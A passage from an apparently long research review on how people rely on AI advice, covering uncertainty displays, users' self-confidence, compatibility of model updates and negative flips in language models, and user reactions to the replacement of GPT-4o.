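| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

Clinicians improved with the AI in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI alone in only three, those where they were already more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

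In the four studies where the AI was stronger, clinicians accepted at most 15% of the wrong advice they disagreed with and rejected at least 59% of the right advice. They would have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI more often.

A strong AI is also hard to beat because it is right in most of the cases where it and the user disagree. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in 1,025 of the disagreements and the clinicians in 485. Even if the clinicians had kept all 485 of their right answers, they would have had to switch to the AI's answer in more than half of the 1,025 cases to be more accurate than the AI. They switched in 376 (37%).

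The large gain in the X-ray study deserves some suspicion. The published counts cover 288 decisions, although seven orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would make only 84. In 14 of the 288 decisions, the doctor's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, yet the doctor's final answer was right in ten of those 14. Wrong advice can hardly have supplied the right answer, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the image twice. These studies weren't designed to isolate the effect of uncertainty displays, but they show where a display could help. In the first five rows, it could help mostly by persuading clinicians to accept more of the AI's correct advice.

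### How sure are people of themselves?

A user choosing between her own answer and the AI's has to judge how reliable each one is. Suppose an AI correctly reports that it is 70% likely to be right on a yes-or-no question. The user disagrees, feels 85% sure, and keeps her answer, but people who feel that sure are right only 60% of the time. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, the AI is right in 61% of disagreements like this one. She made the worse choice because she overestimated her own accuracy, even though the display was accurate and she read it correctly.

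People tend to take less advice when they are more self-confident. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. For each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI fell by 42%.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same tendency among 121 people in Britain. Participants read short, anonymous summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction and were told that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate.

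| Share of conflicting AI predictions accepted | Stated accuracy 51% | Stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was more confident than the median | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Participant was less confident | 39.8% | 44.9% |

The AI's stated accuracy made a significant difference only when people were fairly sure of themselves. When they were unsure and disagreed with an AI that was barely more accurate than a coin toss, they followed it 40% of the time. That could be reasonable, since their own answers may have been no more accurate than a coin toss.

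Takayanagi and colleagues propose adjusting people's confidence to improve how they rely on AI advice. They estimate that this could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but they did not test it. The estimate is an upper bound, based on comparing how often more and less confident people accepted advice. It assumes perfect control over people's confidence, and that people made less confident would behave like people who were already unsure. To achieve the full gain, a designer would have to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong. This requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong, and a system with that knowledge could correct them instead.

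Participants' confidence was related to how positive or negative a summary sounded, so the researchers suggest changing the tone of the text. But an investor might reasonably object to a system that reworded the evidence to make her feel less sure.

Ma and colleagues aimed only to bring people's confidence into line with their own accuracy. They tried three methods on people working without an AI: considering the opposite answer, treating each prediction as a bet, and getting feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both improved calibration, but people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

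When Ma and colleagues then added an AI, participants with calibrated self-confidence rejected less of its correct advice and performed better than participants whose self-confidence had not been calibrated, but they accepted just as much wrong advice. These results would be expected if most people began overconfident, because someone who learns that she is less accurate than she thought becomes more willing to take advice but does not learn which advice is wrong.

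*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes earlier work in which a decline in the AI's accuracy lowered people's confidence in themselves. The less accurate AI led to more joint mistakes, and people took the negative feedback personally. A user may therefore come to doubt her own judgment when she needs it most because the AI has become less reliable.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, separated the person's confidence from the model's. They recruited 112 people for a salary task like Zhang and colleagues' and chose equal numbers of cases in which people tended to be sure or unsure and the model was sure or unsure. The published version (2025) reports that uncertainty estimates raised accuracy when the person was unsure and the model was confident. In those cases the model's answer is a better option than the user's own, and the user can see this from the score. When both are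 unsure, the score can only confirm that the case is hard.

### Telling people what they are good at

A user who sees a low confidence score may not know whether she is likely to do better than the AI. *'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that compared AI recommendations alone, recommendations with uncertainty displays, and displays with added guidance on what people and the AI system are each capable of.

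The displays alone improved neither joint performance nor people's mental models of the AI. With the guidance, people were significantly better at relying on themselves when they should, and joint performance improved somewhat. The difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more than people's skill with numbers or familiarity with the format, though that analysis was exploratory.

The guidance gave users information about their own accuracy, which a confidence score leaves out. A reader who sees 55% beside an answer learns something about the AI, but not whether they themselves are likely to be right 40% or 75% of the time. Such guidance has to be true, so someone must find out where people are stronger before writing it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that they had an extra fact, but it gave them almost no advantage.

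The results also fit the second city-photo experiment, in which knowing that the AI's scores were wrong did not improve people's decisions. Those participants learned something about the AI, but not which photographs they could recognise themselves.

### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

Other designs try to make people think harder about every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three of them in a preregistered experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answers first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

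One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument that pointed to an answer but left them to work it out.

The results below are for the LSAT questions and include only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Some of the wrong advice did no harm because the participant's first answer was also wrong.

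| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Right advice rejected | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

Highlights and withheld answers made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. As with hedges, this helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. If the estimates are taken at face value, highlights prevented 18 wrong acceptances per 100 pieces of wrong advice and caused 14 wrong rejections per 100 pieces of right advice. They therefore reduce mistakes only if the AI is right in fewer than 56% of disagreements. For withheld answers, the limit is about 70%. If the AI were right in 90% of disagreements and people reacted the same way, highlights would cause about 11 more mistaken choices per 100 disagreements, and withheld answers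 about five more.

Of the three, only the disclaimer appears to have reduced both kinds of mistake. Bo and colleagues divide the share of right advice accepted by the share of wrong advice accepted, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same beside every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the argument, which on a logic question is enough to expose a mistake.

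A cautious designer might decide not to rely much on this result, because there were only two LSAT questions and the researchers made 36 comparisons with plain advice across the two tasks. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning.

When the answer was withheld in the jar task, participants saw the steps of a calculation and had to do the last one themselves. If any movement towards the AI's figure counts as accepting it, they followed bad advice 57% of the time, compared with 85% for plain advice, but they also ignored good advice more often (33% of the time, compared with 9%). They spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer. In both tasks, participants took significantly longer with highlights than with plain advice, while the disclaimer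 added little time.

None of the designs significantly changed final accuracy. Across all the groups, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46.1% with the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On these questions, their confidence rose more after a bad decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a good one.

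Extra effort can also make results worse. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that depended on several separate facts. Some worked through the same steps as the AI before deciding. This helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it did not improve accuracy or reliance overall. When the researchers also asked people to reflect on how useful each source document was, results got worse, probably because the work became too demanding.

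The number of correct answers can be the wrong measure of good decisions when some errors do more harm than others. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* used a skin-cancer screening task, and its participants preferred calling a harmless mole cancerous to missing a cancer. Someone who rejects an AI's correct verdict of "harmless" and sees a doctor has under-relied on the AI and lowered her score, but she has lost only the time the visit took. An AI that helps her miss fewer cancers may be worth using even if it leads to some extra false alarms.

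### The same display on different tasks

Cohen and colleagues' later experiments show how much the task matters. In one, 100 people solved the visual puzzles with different kinds of help, and in the other, 80 people answered LSAT questions. In both, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time.

| Final answers correct | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – |
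| AI's answer with probabilities for every option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer alone | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| AI's answer with a language model's explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer more than doubled people's accuracy, and no further information made a significant difference. On the LSAT questions, explanations by ChatGPT-5 helped a great deal, and people who saw them were the only group to do better than the AI. They accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer.

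As with the maths solutions, people could probably check a verbal argument for themselves, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, explanations of the puzzles raised people's confidence but did not change their accuracy. Each group had 20 people, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Participants did not use all the information in the probabilities shown with the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top probability is far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for participants who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. Most of this advantage came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers (95.0%, compared with 75.8% for the participants).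 The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

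## How can a more accurate AI make its users perform worse?

A user's accurate mental model of an AI can become wrong when a developer replaces the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a doctor uses a system that is 95% accurate and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its replacement is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know this.

Suppose she sees 1,000 patients with each version. She accepts every prediction about an elderly patient and checks the others carefully enough to catch any mistake. The old version makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients, and she catches every one. The new version makes 20, but she accepts them all because they are about elderly patients.

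### What makes an update compatible?

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied this idea to people's expectations. An update is compatible with one user's mental model if the new version is right wherever she trusted the old version and the old version was right:

$$m(x)\ \text{and}\ A(x,h_1(x))\ \Rightarrow\ A(x,h_2(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

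Here h₁ and h₂ are the old and new versions, m(x) is true if the user trusts the AI on input x, and A is true if the recommendation is right. Removing m(x) requires the new version to be right on every input the old version got right. An update that meets this stricter condition is compatible with every user's mental model.

A new mistake about a younger patient would not make the update incompatible for this doctor, because she never trusted the system there. It could catch out a colleague who did. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them believes, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to the stricter condition. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

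$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{inputs both versions get right}}{\text{inputs the old version gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old version is right on 80 inputs out of 100 and the new one on 85:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right (80) | 68 | 12 |
| Old version wrong (20) | 17 | 3 |

The score is 68/80, or 0.85. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, a user who knew the old error boundary perfectly earned $3.20 per 100 inputs. If she keeps accepting the same 80 answers after the update, she gains 4 cents for each of the 68 that are still right and loses 16 cents for each of the 12 that are now wrong, so she earns 80 cents. Once she has learned the new boundary, she can earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update.

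The score is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. If all 15 errors were new, it would still be 65/80, or 0.81, not 0 as Bansal and colleagues write. Two versions with unrelated mistakes would also score 0.85. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a second score, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the table this is 3/15, or 0.20, so most of the mistakes would be unfamiliar to users.

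### What happened to players after an update

Bansal and colleagues tested AI updates in the assembly-line game, where players accept an AI's label for a box or press a button that always gives the right one. The AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75 of 150. For one group, the rule behind its mistakes stayed the same, presumably with fewer boxes meeting it. For a second, a rule such as "blue and square" became "small, blue and square", so the AI made no new kinds of mistake. For the third, the new rule covered boxes the AI had previously labelled correctly.

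Compatible updates improved players' results, but players who received the incompatible update did worse than those whose AI stayed at 80% accuracy. After the incompatible update, players' performance fell, then levelled off as they learned the new rule. Bansal and colleagues give no figure for how much of the loss these players had recovered by round 150.

The payoffs made it hard for players to recover fully. Even a player who knew the new rule immediately would have gained only 15 cents over the last 75 rounds, and accepting a single wrong label cost 16 cents. In a longer game, players who had learned the new rule would eventually have come out ahead, unless another update arrived first. The experiment shows that a better AI can make people's results worse for a while, but how long depends on the payoffs and how quickly people learn.

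### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues tested how often retraining causes this problem. They trained logistic regression classifiers and small neural networks on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Method | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
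| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.40 means that the new classifier got 60% of the old one's right answers wrong, which is surprising for an improvement. On a yes-or-no question, a new version with this score can be more accurate only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks patients by risk, and it can rise while the number of right yes-or-no predictions falls. The hospital result may therefore partly reflect a change in the risk cutoff above which the classifier predicts death.

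Some incompatibility arises even without new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same credit records, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. On average, the second model was also right on 94.5% of the examples the first got right.

Errors in training data can make a program much worse on one kind of input even as its overall accuracy rises. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a program for reading printed characters on five times as many examples, but some labels mixed up the digit zero and the letter o. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, while accuracy on zeros fell from 89% to 10%. The researchers imagine a finance department that catches forged receipts by searching for names such as "G00gle", spelled with zeros. The department would miss more forgeries after switching to the program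 with higher overall accuracy.

### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a term for this to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_c = L + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[h_1(x)=y]\,L.$$

L is the ordinary loss, which is larger when the model gives the correct label y a lower probability. The bracketed term is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 otherwise. When λ is 1, training counts the loss twice on examples the old version got right and once on the rest. A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding new errors.

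At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of AUROC on all three prediction tasks. Beyond about the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility lowered AUROC more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

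Giving up some accuracy can leave users better off. Suppose a developer can replace the 80% accurate version in the worked example with either a fully compatible version that is 82% accurate or an incompatible one that is 85% accurate. Users who keep their old habits earn $3.20 per 100 inputs with the compatible version and 80 cents with the incompatible one. Users who have learned the new error boundary earn $3.28 and $3.40, respectively. If users switched from old habits to perfect knowledge all at once, they would earn more overall with the incompatible version only if they switched within about the first 5% of its lifetime.

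The penalty can't repair bad training data. When Srivastava and colleagues swapped some labels between pictures of cars and trucks, the penalty improved both compatibility and overall accuracy, but accuracy on cars and trucks often remained below the overall figure.

Developers can also try to preserve how a system behaves for an individual user when they upgrade it. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a method for phones that trains a new personal model on the old one's predictions for inputs stored on the device. In a film-tagging test with 19 users, average accuracy changed by +1.9, +0.6 and −0.3 points after three different upgrades. But steady average accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility, because a new model could correct some of the old one's errors and make as many new ones.

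### Negative flips in language models

Researchers call an input the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts these flips as a share of all inputs, which would be 12% in the worked example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count them as a share of only the inputs the old version got right. That share is 15%, which equals one minus the compatibility score.

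In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied Bansal and colleagues' idea to language models further trained for particular tasks. Replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy on a multiple-choice language test from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all questions were negative flips, which Llama 1 had answered correctly and Llama 2 got wrong. Llama 2 therefore answered correctly only 86% of the questions that Llama 1 had got right, a compatibility score of 0.86. Negative flips were rarer when the new model was much better than the old one.

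Their remedy trains a small set of extra weights for the new model. Where the model being trained would choose the wrong next token, training pulls its predictions towards the old model's. Elsewhere, it pulls them towards the ordinary new model's. For the Llama update, this cut negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the old model was weak. On school maths, Phi 1 was right only 3.4% of the time, and training its successor towards its predictions lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points while removing hardly any flips.

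Counting flips from single answers is unreliable when a model's answers vary. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right every time it answers, two runs would give a compatibility score of about 0.90, even though the model hasn't changed. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, with 11.0% of questions reliably improving and 10.3% reliably getting worse. Comparing single answers missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

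Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same pattern in larger commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced. They asked each model each of 900 questions 50 times, and counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and moved the success rate by at least 20 points.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
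|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so everyday questions would probably show fewer changes. The losses can be larger in a narrow job. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that grade search results. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini misgraded 28.0% of the results that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 but misgraded 5.7% of the results that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

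None of these studies tested users, and a negative flip does not necessarily change what a user expects. Someone who expects a model to be good at economics has no expectation about each question. If the flips are scattered and the model gets better at economics overall, she can go on trusting it. A decline across a whole subject matters more. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Both models' overall scores rose, but a physicist using Llama 3.1 or a lawyer using Qwen 3 could have ended up with a worse assistant.

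### Can one score describe an open-ended assistant?

The compatibility score assumes that every answer is either right or wrong for everyone, but some users need stricter compliance than others. In Xu and Wu's last row, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points when the marking required exact compliance, but by only 0.04 points when it tolerated small differences in format. A program that needs an exact format might break after this update, while a person reading the same answers might not notice a change.

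People also rely on qualities they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met requirements for an answer, both when the prompt stated them and when it didn't. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases after an update. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A user who expected skimmable answers would have had to start asking for them, and a test of factual accuracy would not have detected the change.

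Echterhoff and colleagues tried to adapt the measure to summaries. They counted a flip whenever the new model's summary of a text matched the wording of a reference summary less closely than the old model's did. Llama 2 did worse than Llama 1 on 49% of texts, although its average score was slightly higher. If two equally good models merely chose different words, each would score worse than the other on about half the texts, so the size of the drops is more informative than their number.

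They also argue that consistency is useful even when both versions are wrong, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. An editor who knows that an assistant always writes dates in the American order can correct them quickly. If a new version mixes the two orders, she has to check every date. The original score doesn't measure this change because neither version gets all the dates right.

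A developer could still use the score for an open-ended assistant by applying it separately to each requirement over repeated answers and giving more weight to what users often need. Even then, a test may include examples people rarely encounter, and some losses may be worth accepting for a large gain in accuracy, as Srivastava and colleagues caution.

### Can an uncertainty display make up for an incompatible update?

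If the doctor's new system showed low confidence on the elderly patients it got wrong, she could catch those mistakes without knowing about the update. Bansal and colleagues suggest sharing confidence scores for this reason, but note that classifiers' scores are often poorly calibrated. In Srivastava and colleagues' credit experiment, most of the new errors had low confidence, but some had high confidence.

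Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open models. They measured how well the new model's confidence separates negative flips (new errors on questions the old model got right) from the right answers it has kept. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 on a multiple-choice test, 0.61 to 0.81 on programming and 0.57 to 0.68 on hard mathematics. On the multiple-choice test, it fell to about 0.6 when they included questions that the old model had also got wrong. Confidence is low on these old errors as well as new ones, so it can still help users who want to avoid mistakes, since they have reason to check both.

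In the worked example, a display with an AUROC of 0.82 would recover only part of the user's loss. Suppose it warns about nine of the 12 new errors and eight of the 68 answers that are still right, which gives that AUROC. If she presses the button whenever she sees a warning, she accepts 60 right answers and three wrong ones and earns $1.92, recovering a little under half of what the update cost her. If the display instead flags five of the errors and 11 of the right answers, its AUROC is 0.63, close to the figures for hard mathematics, and she earns only $1.16.

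These calculations assume that she checks the display on inputs where she has learned to trust the AI, which is where she has the least reason to check it. She also has to know what the scores mean. People in the dot experiment learned to correct for an overconfident AI, but an update can change the scores as well as the answers, so a correction that worked for the old version may mislead her about the new one. None of the display experiments described earlier included an incompatible update.

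Adding a self-monitoring feature can be an incompatible update, because a model that learns to decline questions it can't answer may also start declining some that it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses this by leaving the answering model unchanged and setting the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers would be lost.

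Another possibility is to keep the old model and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions. Of three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also missed questions that the new one would have got right. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a developer should expect to do less well.

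Developers can also show users what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls while avoiding lava. After each update, some participants watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where their scores differed most. They were better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed, especially when it had made the agent worse. The researchers could find this board because they had an exact rule for scoring both versions. A chatbot's developer has no such rule for most of what people ask. Bansal and colleagues also warn that frequent updates could leave users with too many changes to learn.

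## Do people notice when a model is changed or replaced, and how do they respond?

A user who knows that a model has changed can check whether her old expectations still hold. If nobody tells her, she has to notice it from the model's answers.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (*What Lies Beneath?*, 2025) tested whether people can notice a change of model, using two face-recognition models that Microsoft released in 2017 and 2021. The researchers asked 252 people to identify the subjects of portraits from the American Civil War. Each person ran eight searches, each with one of the two models chosen at random. Each search returned a ranked list of photographs that might show the same person, and the participant looked through them for a match.

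On these portraits, the newer model retrieved 76% of the correct matches and the older one 54%. The older model returned 378 results on average, compared with 20 for the newer one. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. The screen showed them the number of results and the waiting time for both searches.

Over 1,764 comparisons, participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time. They were right in 57.0% of the cases where it had changed and 38.4% of the cases where it hadn't. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed. But participants tended to answer "different" in both cases, and did so slightly more often when nothing had changed (62%) than when something had (57%), so their answers didn't help identify when the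 model had changed.

The number of results would probably have been a good clue, but neither it nor the waiting time significantly affected participants' answers. Participants relied on how accurate the model had seemed, which depended partly on the portrait. They rated a model higher when they found a match and lower when they ruled people out, so a difficult portrait could make the better model look bad.

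Across two thousand searches, participants rated the newer model higher than the older one on average, 33.6 versus 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. But the reported test implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the newer model would be higher than one of the older model only 58% of the time, so the improvement would be hard to see from one search with each.

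### Did the better model help people who did not notice it?

Participants using the newer model spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through 12 fewer results. They were also more likely to decide that a photograph was a match. Believing that the model had changed had almost no effect on their behavior.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that the model retrieved | 54% | 76% |
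| Retrieved matches that participants found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| Participants' chosen matches that were right | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| False-positive rate when the results held no match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement in people's performance minimal, but the second row counts only matches that appeared in the search results, so it leaves out those the older model never retrieved. Multiplying the first two rows suggests that people found about 30% of all the correct matches with the older model and 48% with the newer one. The estimate is rough because the two rows come from separate analyses, but the gain is large. People didn't need to notice the update to benefit from it, because the newer model retrieved more of the correct photographs.

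Participants' own judgment did not improve, though. When the results held no correct match, they were about as likely as before to accept a wrong one. The experiment didn't include an update that made the model worse, which is where failing to notice would do the most harm.

Eight searches also give people very little experience. For their second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in photographs of the period. In April 2023, the site had added the newer model and kept the older one, with a button to switch between them. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary. They knew which model was which, but nobody had told them how the two differed.

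Users preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27 and both together for 19. These preferences were partly a matter of taste. One user stopped looking through the older model's long lists after the first 50 results, while another enjoyed knowing the right face might be far down the page.

The users also formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. One thought that the newer model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought that the older one used a wider range of features. Two suspected that the older model gave extra weight to soldiers' caps. One concluded that the newer model could read words on the photographs. Two found the older model slower, although both models took the same time to return results.

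Such theories can affect what people check. Someone who thinks a model reads inscriptions may trust a match too much because the photograph has a name on it. Mohanty and colleagues did not test the theories or record how people acted on them, so the diaries don't show how much harm the theories did. But telling experienced users "this is the new model" was not enough to give them a shared or consistent idea of what had changed.

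### The replacement of GPT-4o

Users are almost certain to notice a change when the developer announces it and removes the old model from the menu. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February.

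Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. These figures include the 6% that described both.

People who used GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks, found prompts that suited it and built routines around its output. One person who used it in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less reliable on complex professional tasks.

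A replacement model can slow down users who have learned where the old one fails, even if the new one is better. Suppose a copywriter has 100 briefs a month. The old model handles 80 of them well, and she knows which 20 to write herself, which takes her ten hours at half an hour each. The new model handles 90 well, but she doesn't yet know which ones. She spends six minutes checking each of the 100 drafts and half an hour rewriting each of the ten bad ones, for a total of 15 hours. Once she has learned which ten briefs to write herself, she'll need only five hours.

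The posts can't show how common this kind of loss was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes to it, and a post could be counted in two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
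| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and history of working together | 11.4% |

The last row comes closest to measuring lost working knowledge, but 11.4% is probably an underestimate. A copywriter's complaint that GPT-5 could not do what GPT-4o did might be counted under response quality or the lack of an alternative. The categories also overlap with attachment. Of the posts in the last row, 63% also cited trust or the relationship, and in Lai's study nearly half of the posts about practical dependence expressed attachment. Someone who calls a model "dependable" may mean that she can predict its answers, that it comforts her, or both.

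Small differences between the rows mean little. Wu has so far checked only the sorting by reason, comparing it with one human coder's sorting of 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good.

Users also objected to changes that OpenAI made while GPT-4o was still available. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 20.9% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as new safety mechanisms or switching to another model. Another 11.6% asked for a fairer transition, with reasonable notice, time to migrate or an adequate replacement. Slightly more posts demanded that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility (46.3%) than demanded access to GPT-4o (42.1%).

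### Grief over a companion

Other users felt a personal loss, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. One who had named the assistant wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Knowing exactly which tasks GPT-5 could do would not have helped this person.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts from the first 48 hours. He attributes the difference to how people in each culture see themselves in relation to others, but did not test that explanation.

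Users who feel that a model has changed may also be wrong about what changed. Many said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and scored the responses with their own automated tool. Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, with no significant difference among the three models. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 versus 8.41) but lower on avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 versus 9.70).

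In one conversation where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A user who trusted GPT-4o because it seemed to understand her would have been relying on a model that was weak at recognising this crisis early on.

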